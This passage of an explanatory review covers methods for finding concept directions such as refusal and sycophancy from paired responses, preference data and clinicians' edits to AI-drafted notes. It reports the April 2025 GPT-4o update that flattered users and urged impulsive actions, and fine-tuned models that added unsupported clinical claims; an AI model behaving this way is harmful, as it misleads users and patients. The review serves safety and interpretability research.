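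The theorem sets no minimum on how often concepts must change separately, because it assumes unlimited data without noise. A real log would need more than a handful of pairs in which they do. If 98% of pairs change refusal and length together, 1% change only refusal and 1% change only length, the average number of changes per pair is 1.98 in the true basis and 2 in the rotated one. Random differences in wording could easily hide a gap of 0.02. The useful size of a log is therefore closer to the number of pairs in which the concepts change separately than to the total number of pairs.

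### How many concepts may vary

The concepts in V must have independent directions, so there can be no more of them than the activation has coordinates. In the two-dimensional toy model, refusal and apology already reach that limit. If we added length as a third concept with direction (0, 2), a difference of (2, 0) could mean one unit more refusal, or two units more apology and two units less length. Sparsity favours the refusal explanation here, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

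Older results on learning sparse combinations allow more directions than coordinates, but they usually require any small group of directions to be close to orthogonal. Joshi and colleagues consider this unrealistic for related concepts in language models. Their guarantee allows narrow angles between directions, but instead limits how many concepts vary and requires them to vary in different combinations.

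This limit affects which pairs are suitable. Joshi and colleagues give a social media post and its reply as an example of a pair that is easy to collect, and in their appendix they even pair any two snippets sampled from existing data sets. Two unrelated texts can differ in language, subject, genre, author and every fact they mention. Over a large collection of such pairs, V would include nearly everything the model represents, and subtraction would no longer reduce the number of concepts that have to fit.

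Pairs that share a prompt fit the theory better, since the subject, the language and the user's request mostly stay fixed. They only partly solve the problem, because V includes every concept that changes in any pair. Two answers to a chemistry question may name different solvents, and two answers to a legal question may cite different statutes. Over millions of varied prompts, these differences could add up to more concepts than there are coordinates. A researcher could restrict the log to a narrow type of request, such as requests that the model sometimes refuses, but the narrower log might lose the pairs that separate refusal from length.

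A researcher working with a real log would not know the size of V and would have to guess how many columns to learn. In one test, Joshi and colleagues gave the SSAE more columns than there were concepts in the data. The recovery score, which has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.990 to 0.700 on word pairs in which gender and language both varied, and from 0.932 to 0.691 on true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. Yet the vectors from the larger SSAEs steered activations more accurately, and Joshi and colleagues could not tell whether the lower scores reflected more mixing of concepts.

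### What the recovery scores measure

The score in these tests is the mean correlation coefficient. It matches each learned entry to one true concept, choosing the matching with the highest total correlation, and averages the absolute correlations. A score of 1 means perfect recovery apart from order and scale.

On artificial data with known concepts, the method worked as the theorem predicts. With ten concepts, up to seven of which changed in each pair, the SSAE scored 0.993, compared with 0.769 for an autoencoder with the same architecture but no sparsity constraint. These data were built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the result shows that the training procedure works when the theory applies, but not whether the theory applies to language models.

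The true concept strengths are unknown for real activations, so the score usually compares training runs with different random starting points. Agreement between runs is necessary for identifiability but not sufficient, because a method could learn the same wrong direction every time. Joshi and colleagues also choose the sparsity cap and learning rate by how well runs agree, so the scores partly reflect that selection.

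The 2025 version of the paper used activations from Llama-3.1-8B, mostly for pairs of single words or short phrases. When gender, language or both changed, the SSAE scored 0.991 and the autoencoder without sparsity scored 0.936. The largest set used phrases such as "purple toroidal shoe", with ten possible values each for shape, colour and object. Every switch between two values counted as a concept, which gave 135 concepts, and up to three changed at once. On this set, the SSAE scored 0.906 and the autoencoder without sparsity scored 0.661.

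This last test shows that sparsity makes training more repeatable, but the theorem cannot explain the result. If each colour has its own direction, the change from red to blue plus the change from blue to green equals the change from red to green. The 135 directions then span at most 27 dimensions, nine for each attribute, so they are far from independent. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that treating categories as two-way contrasts is slightly misleading, and they call for a better way to handle categories.

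The revised version compared SSAEs with publicly released SAEs for two smaller models. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B came from GemmaScope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs trained on its Gemma models.

| Data | Gemma-2-2B: SSAE | Gemma-2-2B: GemmaScope | Pythia-70M: SSAE | Pythia-70M: released SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated concepts | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.709 | 0.697 |
| Sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.634 | 0.430 | 0.493 |
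| Refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.478 | 0.415 |

The SSAE's clearest advantage is on correlated concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The test uses words for professions, with some pairs switching between English and French and others between English and German. By design, each pair makes only one of these switches, although the paper's examples include "headmaster" and "headmistress", which differ in gender. The result is evidence that an SSAE can separate related concepts without being told which switch each pair makes, but not that it can do so when several concepts change in the same pair. In Pythia-70M, the SSAE's lead over the released SAE nearly disappeared, though three SAEs that the researchers trained themselves scored only 0.519 to 0.549.

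### Sycophancy and refusal

In Gemma-2-2B, the SSAE beat GemmaScope by only 0.011 on refusal and by 0.073 on sycophancy. In Pythia-70M, however, it had the lowest sycophancy score of the five methods that used no labels. Probes trained with labels did much better, scoring 1.000 on sycophancy and 0.900 on refusal in Gemma-2-2B, and 0.983 and 0.567 in Pythia-70M.

These comparisons are hard to interpret exactly. A released SAE comes in only one version, so its score cannot measure agreement between runs and presumably comes from another comparison, perhaps with labels. If the SSAE's scores are also correlations with labels, its best entry accounts for about half of the variance in sycophancy (0.707² ≈ 0.50) and about 39% in refusal. If they measure agreement between runs, the learned directions differ noticeably between runs. Either result would be too weak for a safety monitor when labels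 are available. The probes' scores suggest that Gemma-2-2B's activations contain the information and that the difficulty is finding it without labels.

The two safety tests also did little to test the method's main advantage, which is separating concepts that change together. Joshi and colleagues write that SSAEs exploit natural variation, but they note in a footnote that the tests used existing contrastive data sets. They also observe that such data sets usually vary the same single concept in every pair. With only one intended concept, there is nothing to separate, and the diversity condition holds trivially. The results therefore neither support nor refute the idea that an SSAE could extract refusal from edits or regenerated answers, where length and tone also change.

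A good recovery score also doesn't guarantee good steering. Joshi and colleagues tested steering mainly by adding a vector to a text's activation and measuring the cosine between the result and the activation of a target text. For example, they learned an English-to-French vector from words for household objects and applied it to words for professions. Vectors from SSAEs with higher recovery scores tended to bring activations closer to the target. In Llama-3.1-8B, the match was best at the last layer and almost as good around layers 13 to 15 of 32.

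They also generated text with a gender vector, which they learned from contrastive prompts based on short biographies. Given the opening "The physicist worked late in the laboratory to", Gemma-2-2B wrote about a man in all three unsteered continuations. With the vector at strength 2, all three were about a woman but were ungrammatical, because each began with "her" or "herself" where the sentence needed a verb. At strength 5, one continuation began "sheathe the sun in silence" and later called the physicist "he". The vector seems to have promoted the letters "she" as well as the concept of a woman, a fault that cosine similarity with a target activation would not reveal.

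*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the SSAE paper, tested how well common methods, including SAEs and probes, separate concepts such as sentiment, subject area, voice and tense. Most features responded to only one concept, but steering a feature often affected many concepts, even in idealised settings. A sensible test of directions learned from logs would therefore measure length, tone and other likely side effects as well as the target behaviour.

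### Learning from filtered collections or from behaviour

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) also avoids single-concept pairs. It uses concept-conditional data sets, which are collections filtered, with some noise, for particular values of one or more concepts. The paper proves that n + 2 data sets, including one unfiltered collection, are typically enough to recover n concepts. Seven data sets would typically be enough for five concepts, even if the data had a thousand underlying dimensions. The researcher does not have to know which concepts each filter used. For any two concepts, however, one filter must involve the first but not the second, and another must involve the second but not the first. The SSAE places the same requirement on changes within pairs.

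Logs contain obvious candidates for such collections, including all the answers that users regenerated. But the theory assumes that a filter depends only on its chosen concepts plus random noise, and a user's decision to regenerate may depend on almost anything in the answer. The team's language-model experiment used labelled true and false answers from TruthfulQA to steer a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model towards truthfulness, and did not test the n + 2 result either. Adding the average difference raised accuracy from 25.7% to 28.8%. Giving more weight to pairs that resembled the current question raised it to 29.5%, but changed the model's other predictions more. This weighting might suit logs because they cover many topics.

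*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) needs no paired data. It sorts prompts into classes by how the model responds, such as a low, medium or high probability of refusal. A concept is a causal differentiating concept for two classes if a prompt can't move from one class to the other without changing it, and if changing it alone is enough for some prompts. The method learns a short list of features that predicts the class, while searching for examples from different classes whose features differ in only one entry. It assumes that every concept is the only difference between some two classes. This is stricter than the SSAE's assumption, which allows every pair to differ in several concepts.

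Goyal and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, using real biographies and simulated behaviour that depended on gender and occupation. Its mean correlation coefficient with the known concepts was 0.81, against 0.51 for SAEs. They then applied the method to the same model's refusals, using harmful prompts, harmless prompts and prompts that only look harmful. It learned two features, which they interpreted as harmfulness and topic from a plot, because there were no known concepts to compare with. The approach would be fairly easy to try on a log, because it needs only the prompts, the model's activations and its probability of refusing, not user feedback.

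## Choices between two responses: what preference data can reveal

The safety tests of the SSAE used contrastive data sets, so they could not show whether pairs from ordinary use vary in the way the method requires. Preference data come closer to ordinary use. To produce these data, people read two or more responses to the same prompt and choose the one they like best. Developers use the choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response, and then train a chat model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

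In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference data sets for the concepts that differ between responses. They posted a first version in October 2025 and published a revised one at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Their method closely resembles an SSAE but uses text embeddings instead of activations. A text embedding is a vector that summarises a whole text, and it comes from a different model from the one that wrote the response.

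### From pairs to named features

The method has three steps:

1. Compute an embedding of each response, subtract one from the other, and train an SAE on the differences. The SAE has 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. The sign of a feature's value shows which response has more of it.
2. Give a language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active, and ask it to describe the difference in words. A second language model then judges 300 other pairs using only that description. Keep the feature if these judgements correlate significantly with its values.
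3. For each remaining feature, fit a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from the feature while controlling for length.

In symbols, the regression is

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ),

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, σ turns any number into a probability, and α, β and γ are constants that the regression estimates. A positive β means that, for a given difference in length, people tend to choose the response with more of the feature.

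The first two steps ignore people's choices. They find the features that vary within pairs, which Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. Expressed preferences are the features that predict which response people choose. If the two responses in every pair are equally secular, no number of choices can show whether people prefer secular answers. Measurable preferences matter more for finding concept directions because they indicate which concepts the shifts within pairs contain.

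Movva and colleagues tested how much the features capture by comparing them with a reward model they trained on the same data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives A a higher probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five data sets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766.

| Data set | Where the pairs come from | Reward model | SAE features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
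|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to a public site compare two models | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | Annotators compare answers from 21 models | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators compare four answers from one model | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | Users upvote comments that people wrote | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | Annotators compare an AI assistant's answers | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

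The features nearly match the reward model on LMArena, which is the closest of the five datasets to a deployed service. They do worst on HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. One likely reason is that the method does not use the prompt, and whether a refusal is the better response depends on the request. When Movva and colleagues predicted choices directly from the embeddings, adding terms that combined the prompt with the response raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

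The descriptions are rough. Their average correlation with the features' values was 0.33, and a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass the significance test with 300 pairs, even after correcting for testing 32 features. Still, about 20 of the 32 features passed in a typical data set, compared with about five when principal components replaced the SAE. The features also overlap with the reasons people give. In Community Alignment, where some annotators explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones.

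The number of features chosen affects which concepts the method can find. On Community Alignment, 24 features were distinct and describable when the method used 32, and 72 were when it used 128. A concept that rarely varies, like many safety concepts, could easily have no feature of its own in the smaller set.

### Refusals in LMArena and HH-RLHF

In LMArena, refusing the user's request is the feature most strongly linked to people's choices. It is active in 16% of pairs, and the response with more of it has a win rate 31 percentage points lower than the response with less. Movva and colleagues put the responses in random order, so the two win rates should be equally far from 50%, at about 34.5% and 65.5%. Where the feature was strongest, one response typically declined a toxic or sexual request and the other complied, and users almost always chose the one that complied.

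The name "refusal" describes this feature only roughly. In a separate check, a language model found an explicit refusal in 8.8% of LMArena pairs. If that count is right, at least 45% of the pairs in which the feature is active contain no explicit refusal. The feature may also cover hedging and partial answers, so its direction in embedding space does not represent refusal alone.

Annotators in HH-RLHF had the opposite preference. The win rate was 14 points lower for responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing. This feature was active in 9% of pairs. Movva and colleagues warn that developers who mix such data sets may be training on contradictory signals.

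The contradiction affects the search for a refusal direction only if people's choices serve as the labels. The standard recipe for contrast pairs would subtract the rejected response from the chosen one in every LMArena pair and average the differences. A feature's share of that average is roughly the fraction of pairs in which it is active, multiplied by its effect on the win rate. Refusal is active in 16% of pairs and lowers the win rate by 31 points, which gives 0.16 × (−0.31) ≈ −0.05. Headings, lists and bold text are active in 45% of pairs and raise the win rate by 19 points, which gives 0.45 × 0.19 ≈ 0.09. If both features change by similar amounts when they are active, the average difference would contain more formatting than refusal. In HH-RLHF, the refusal part would have the opposite sign.

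An SAE on the differences avoids this problem, because it can give refusal and formatting separate features whichever response people prefer. Controlling for length in step 3 corrects the estimate of what people prefer, but it doesn't change the features the SAE has already learned. If a refusal feature includes some brevity, it will still include it after the correction.

Movva and colleagues also used the refusal feature to repair the data. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The paper's abstract reports this rise of about 37 percentage points as a 37% safety gain, but nobody measured whether a chat model became safer. Accuracy on the other parts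 of the test did not change significantly. The result is good evidence that a feature learned without labels can locate the pairs in which a safety concept varies, even if its direction is impure.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the links between features and choices are correlations, and one of their examples shows how these can mislead. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Annotators seem to have rejected these responses because sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One user who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for instance, got advice about renting or buying second-hand. The annotators were probably not hostile to the environment, since 75% described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

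### How sampling decides what can vary

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people cannot choose a viewpoint that no response offers. PRISM and Community Alignment show that the choices people are offered depend heavily on how the responses are produced. Both projects asked annotators to start conversations that touched on their values, but the concepts that varied within response pairs differed between the two projects.

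PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 language models at high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. On subjects such as abortion and religion, the main difference between responses was whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment instead asked a single model to write four responses with diverse values. Those responses had a fairly consistent style and differed in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or were optimistic. A researcher could look for a refusal direction in PRISM, but the responses in Community Alignment vary too little in refusal for this, however many choices its annotators made.

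Regenerated answers in a deployed service come from random sampling, as PRISM's responses do, but usually from only one model. The comparison does not show whether PRISM's variation in refusal came from the high temperature or from the 21 models' different policies. If it came mostly from the policies, a log from a single model would contain much less of it. Counting how often one model both refuses and answers the same prompt would measure the variation for that model.

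Pairs from different models have a further problem because each model has its own style. Refusals in LMArena seem to be concentrated in certain models. When Movva and colleagues swapped the 1,000 labels and recalculated the site's ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. If a model that often refuses also writes shorter paragraphs or more formal apologies, those habits will vary along with refusal.

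LMArena has many models, so some of these habits should cancel out. If a company compares only two versions of its own model, the difference in house style is present in every pair, so refusal never changes without it and the SSAE's diversity condition fails. If the log records which version wrote each response, a researcher could always subtract in the same order and then remove the average difference between the versions. This would remove the constant part of the style difference but leave the variation around it, so it would not help if the style shifts when a model refuses.

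### What the embeddings leave out

A direction in embedding space cannot steer a chat model, because the chat model has different activations. An embedding model may also represent a difference between two texts along one direction when a chat model does not. Movva and colleagues aimed to describe data sets, and they make no claim about the models that wrote the responses.

Leaving out the prompt probably matters more for sycophancy than for refusal, because a refusal is usually recognisable on its own. Whether "you're right, that plan makes sense" is sycophantic depends on the plan and on whether the user proposed it. The features in the study closest to sycophancy describe tone. Responses that framed things optimistically and omitted criticism had a win rate 12 points higher in Community Alignment, while Reddit users preferred comments with a critical stance. Optimism and sycophancy overlap,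 but a model can agree with a pessimistic user or give honest good news.

It is also unclear how stable the features are. Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model, and again with a different random seed, and matched the features by the similarity of their descriptions. They found the matched features very similar. Most of the examples they print are similar, but one pairs a feature about withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action with a feature about brief, unspecific responses. Natural pairs are likely to cause this confusion between refusal and length. A correlation between the two runs' feature values, like the recovery score for SSAEs, would be a stricter test.

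The embeddings could still help researchers choose pairs for a later analysis of activations. Movva and colleagues started from two public LMArena releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons, then removed pairs that were not in English or had objectively correct answers. If half the comparisons remained, the 8.8% with an explicit refusal would amount to more than 10,000 pairs. A researcher could run these through an open model, record the activations, and train an SSAE on the differences. That seems to be enough data to study refusal, though the activations would show how the open model processes other models' refusals.

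### Features from a language model's own activations

Several papers from 2025 apply SAEs to a language model's activations on preference data, so they do not need a separate embedding model. Unlike Movva and colleagues' work, they start with SAEs trained on general text and then use the preference data to select or weight the features.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran chosen and rejected answers through Gemma and Llama models and recorded the activation at the final token. They counted how often each SAE feature was active in the chosen answers and in the rejected ones, and kept the 128 features most skewed towards each group. A small network then predicted the preferred answer from the activation's projections onto the directions of those 256 features. With Gemma-2-9B, the network was right 94.4% of the time on a set of safety preferences.

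That figure is weak evidence that the directions represent concepts, because accuracy was still 93.0% when Liu and colleagues replaced the selected directions with random ones. On their red-teaming data, which consist of adversarial requests, the selected directions scored 90.2% and the random ones 88.0%. On TruthfulQA, the scores were 93.6% and 90.7%. Information about which answer is safer seems to be spread so widely through the activation that almost any 256 directions are enough to recover it. But Liu and colleagues report that, in later training of a chat model, their reward model helped slightly more than one that used the whole activation, so the selected directions may generalise better.

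Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward itself. Their model takes the activation at the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, converts it into SAE features, and adds up the features with learned weights:

reward = Σ wᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. One feature that GPT-4o described as harmful or unethical advice received a negative weight, and another that it described as ethical considerations received a positive one. The largest version scored 73.6 overall on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4 when an encoder with random starting weights replaced the SAE's, so in this case the learned features clearly helped. It reached 91.3% on the safety questions, about twice the score of the relabelled LMArena reward model, but it learned from a curated preference set.

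Because the weights are visible, Zhang and colleagues could directly adjust how the reward model scores safety. They found the feature that best separated chosen from rejected answers to safety questions and multiplied its weight, which raised the rewards for safe answers and barely changed those for other answers. This is closer to an intervention on a concept than anything in the embedding study, but it changes how a reward model scores text, not what a chat model writes. They also retrained the layers below the SAE, so the features may no longer match those of the original language model. The feature descriptions should also be treated with caution, since one of the three sample passages for "ethical considerations" only invites the user to ask further questions.

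In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing which concepts preference training changes inside a chat model. They left two Gemma-2 models unchanged and trained a small adapter that could strengthen or weaken SAE features at one layer. The training objective was to make the model favour the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a data set rated by AI. They then switched off the adapter's control over one group of features at a time and measured how much worse it met that objective.

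In the 2-billion-parameter model, the training loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without the features for style and formatting, but only to 2.63 without those for concepts such as honesty, ethics and safety. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style features and to 2.67 without the concept features. Per feature, removing style raised the loss about 37 times as much as removing the concepts in the smaller model, and about 6 times as much in the larger one. This is consistent with the LMArena calculation, where formatting contributed more than refusal to the average difference between chosen and rejected responses.

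But the adapter is a poor model of ordinary preference training. The larger model's win rate on a test of open-ended writing fell from 34.71% to 0.20%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.73% to zero. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extremes. When they retrained it without access to those features, the win rate recovered only to 5.57%. Preference data clearly reward style, but the exact ratios may result from the way this adapter failed.

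These methods also require choosing where in a response to read the activation. Ordinary SAE features often respond to particular tokens, while refusal and sycophancy can extend over a whole answer. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) added a training term that encourages some features to stay similar from one token to the next. Those features tracked a text's subject better than ordinary SAE features. Such features might also help compare two full responses.

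*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) continues this line of work, using SAEs to look for features that separate preferred from dispreferred responses in models after preference training. These papers show that researchers can read SAE features from activations on preference pairs, and that some of the features relate to safety. None of them learns directions from the differences within pairs, as Movva and colleagues did with embeddings and Joshi and colleagues did with activations. The three reward and steering studies also don't use choices from a deployed service. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the first step of Movva and colleagues' method on activations, then test whether adding the resulting refusal vector changes refusals without changing length or formatting.

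### The GPT-4o update and the trouble with approval

When a developer relies on approval from users of a deployed model, the model can become sycophantic, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

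The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. The ratings were probably only part of the cause, since OpenAI also thought that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse. The company did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

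Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users in an A/B test. Such tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results suggested that users liked the update. The company's offline evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive results over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

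In Movva and colleagues' terms, sycophancy was probably a measurable preference in the A/B test, because the old and new versions differed in how sycophantic they were. The test may even have recorded an expressed preference for it. But the ratings did not show that sycophancy was the concept users were responding to. Comparing the two versions' responses might have revealed this, if the analysis also included the prompts.

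Approval is a particularly bad label for sycophancy. Some users will approve of a sycophantic response because it flatters them, which is also what makes it harmful. If users prefer flattery on balance, a steering vector meant to improve answers, but built from approved and disapproved responses, would make the model more sycophantic, and collecting more ratings would not fix this.

Timing makes the problem worse because users rate a response soon after reading it, before they know whether the advice was good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might produce a better training signal, but the signal would still be a judgement of the whole interaction and would not identify a concept.

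A narrower question about the same pairs, such as which response agrees with the user more than the evidence warrants, would give a more useful label. Movva and colleagues did something similar when they compared preferences across data sets. They had a language model read 10,000 pairs from each set and record which response, if either, showed more of a given feature. This is the rank pairing that Shu and colleagues analysed. These labels do not depend on what users like, but the researcher has to name the concept in advance, and the judging model's understanding of it limits how good the directions can be.

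## Clinicians' edits to AI-written notes

An edit shows which words the user changed and what replaced them, which a choice between two responses does not. Clinicians make such edits in their daily work when they use ambient scribes, products that listen to a patient's visit and draft the medical note, which the clinician corrects before signing.

### How many things one edit changes

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the edits that 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine made to 200 notes. They divided the changes into 713 units, each containing the whole sentences around a change, and gave each unit every label that applied from a list of 11. Information about tests and procedures changed in 40.0% of units, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. The team assigned 1,340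 labels, nearly two per unit, so even an edit to a sentence or two often changes more than one kind of information. These figures are rough because agreement between the eight coders was only moderate.

Jeong and colleagues tried to separate such changes in a much larger collection of 30,000 de-identified visits from a deployed scribe. The visits took place between 2023 and 2026 at several US institutions and covered more than 50 specialties. They looked at the part of each note that gives the clinician's assessment and treatment plan. GPT-4o split each revision into atomic edits and described the likely intention behind each. Correcting a diagnosis in three places for one reason counts as one atomic edit, and adding a missing test result to one of those sentences counts as another.

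The team trained an SAE on text embeddings of these descriptions to find recurring kinds of edit. They report that this separated changes in meaning from surface changes better than using the notes before and after editing. This makes sense, because a description such as "replaced a vague diagnosis with a specific one" leaves out the patient, the sentence structure and the length. But they give no measurements for the comparison, and the intentions are GPT-4o's guesses, not the clinicians' own explanations. A researcher could use the SAE's features to sort pairs but not as directions in the scribe's activations, as with the embedding features that Movva and colleagues found.

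An earlier paper, *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4 to infer the preference behind each substantial edit and describe it in words. When a similar task came up, the system added the relevant descriptions to the prompt, which reduced later editing more than the methods it was compared with. However, the user was also GPT-4, following preferences that the researchers had written, such as "bullet points" or "casual tone". Descriptions of real clinicians' intentions are harder to check because there are no written preferences to compare them with.

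### Edits that the model's input does not support

Jeong and colleagues classify atomic edits in three ways:

- **Clinical or non-clinical.** A clinical edit changes the medical content. It may correct an error, add something missing, remove something inessential, make a statement more specific or change how certain it sounds. A non-clinical edit changes only the format, organisation or style.
- **Grounded or ungrounded.** A clinical edit is grounded if the information given to the model supports it. An edit that adds a test result the model never received is ungrounded, even if the result is correct.
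- **Global or personal.** Most clinicians would make a global edit, while a personal edit reflects one clinician's habits.

The estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit combines two figures. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers then checked 20 visits by hand and judged 80% to be true positives. Multiplying the two gives 45.6%. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval for the hand check runs from about 58% to 92%, which would put the share of notes between about 33% and 52%. Ungrounded edits are common even at the low end of that range, and the calculation leaves out any that the language model missed.

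*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians about how and why they edit drafts. Their reasons included transcription errors, overconfident statements and the AI's lack of information about the patient's context. They also edited to reduce legal risk and to meet billing rules, reasons a researcher could not easily infer from the changed words.

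### Fine-tuning on raw and filtered edits

Jeong and colleagues wanted to know what a model learns from edits like these. They could not release real edits, so they built a semi-synthetic data set from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. Three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays from the notes written before discharge. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the clinician's summary of the same stay, first in medical content and then in style.

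Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and judged them all reasonable. But the simulated editing was much heavier than the real editing at Irvine. It averaged about 23 to 25 atomic edits per summary, while Guo and colleagues found fewer than four edit units per note. The difference in units probably explains only part of the gap, because the simulated edits nearly tripled the average length of one model's summaries.

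The edit tagger, a second use of GPT-5.5, split each revision into atomic edits and classified them. Its labels of edits as grounded or ungrounded matched clinicians' judgements in 75% to 80% of cases, depending on which model had written the draft. Its labels matched nurse practitioners' for 18 of 24 edits on whether the edit was clinical, but for only 13 of 25 on whether it was global or personal, which is close to guessing.

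The team then fine-tuned each model to write the edited summaries. In one condition, they used the raw edits. In another, they first reversed every ungrounded edit but kept the grounded and non-clinical ones. The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Model and training data | Match with the clinician's medical terms (0–1) | Share of claims that the input supports | Accuracy rating (1–5) |
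|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, no fine-tuning | 0.253 | 0.900 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, raw edits | 0.380 | 0.753 | 1.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ungrounded edits reversed | 0.371 | 0.880 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, no fine-tuning | 0.230 | 0.864 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, raw edits | 0.359 | 0.799 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, ungrounded edits reversed | 0.355 | 0.876 | 3.2 |

Training on the raw edits made the summaries more like a clinician's, but it also led the models to include claims that the records did not support. For Llama-3.1-8B, too, the match rose from 0.290 to 0.363 and the accuracy rating fell from 2.92 to 1.95. Training with the ungrounded edits reversed kept nearly all of the improvement in match and avoided most of the harm to accuracy. The models trained this way still wrote longer summaries than the originals (220 words on average for Qwen, up from 109), so length alone cannot explain the unsupported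 claims.

The best evidence that ungrounded edits caused the harm is an experiment that reversed different proportions of them. As the proportion reversed rose from 0% to 30%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the share of Qwen's claims supported by the input rose from 0.753 to 0.783, 0.811, 0.828 and 0.880. The match with the clinician's terms stayed between 0.371 and 0.382.

GPT-5.5 wrote, tagged and reversed the edits, so its own edits may have been unusually easy for it to classify. When Claude Opus 4.8 tagged and reversed them instead, filtering helped less, and Qwen's share of supported claims reached only 0.835. In a small blind comparison covering ten hospital stays, nurse practitioners judged the summaries from models trained on raw edits less well grounded than the original model's in eight cases. When the models were trained with ungrounded edits reversed, this happened in only one case. Filtering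 therefore seems to work, but how well depends on the tagger.

### An edit as demonstration, preference and cost

Jeong and colleagues used edits as demonstrations, meaning texts for the model to imitate. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that an edit also supplies two other signals, the user's preference for the new text over the draft and the number of words the user had to change.

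Their theory connects the three signals with what they call the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x).

Here x is the context, such as the user's request, and y and y′ are two possible texts. The function q gives the probability that a user who receives one text edits it into the other. The function π* gives the probability that an ideal model would write each text. The ideal model keeps expected editing low while staying close to the original model. Suppose the ideal model would write "likely has pneumonia" three times as often as "has pneumonia". The equation then requires that users who see "has pneumonia" add "likely" three times as often as users who see "likely has pneumonia" remove it.

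If the equation holds, the probability that a user prefers one text to another depends only on the difference in how much editing the two are expected to need. This justifies applying standard preference-training methods to edits, even though the user wrote one of the two texts. Misra and colleagues also assume that, whatever the draft, users produce the best text with probability at least γ. They prove that editing then reduces the distance between the model's output distribution and the ideal one by at least a fraction γ. If γ is 0.3, at most 70% of the distance remains after one round. Imitating edits should therefore work better when users fix everything at once than when they fix only a little.

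Experiments on summaries and emails partly supported this. When simulated users applied all their preferences to each summary, imitation reduced later editing from 0.95 to 0.54 of the draft's length. When they applied only some, imitation reduced it only to 0.93. Preference training reduced it to 0.83 with the partial edits but raised it to 1.08 with the full ones. Training on both signals together gave 0.21 and 0.36, though preference training alone did better on emails with partial edits. The simulated users were language models, and Misra and colleagues leave a study with people to future work.

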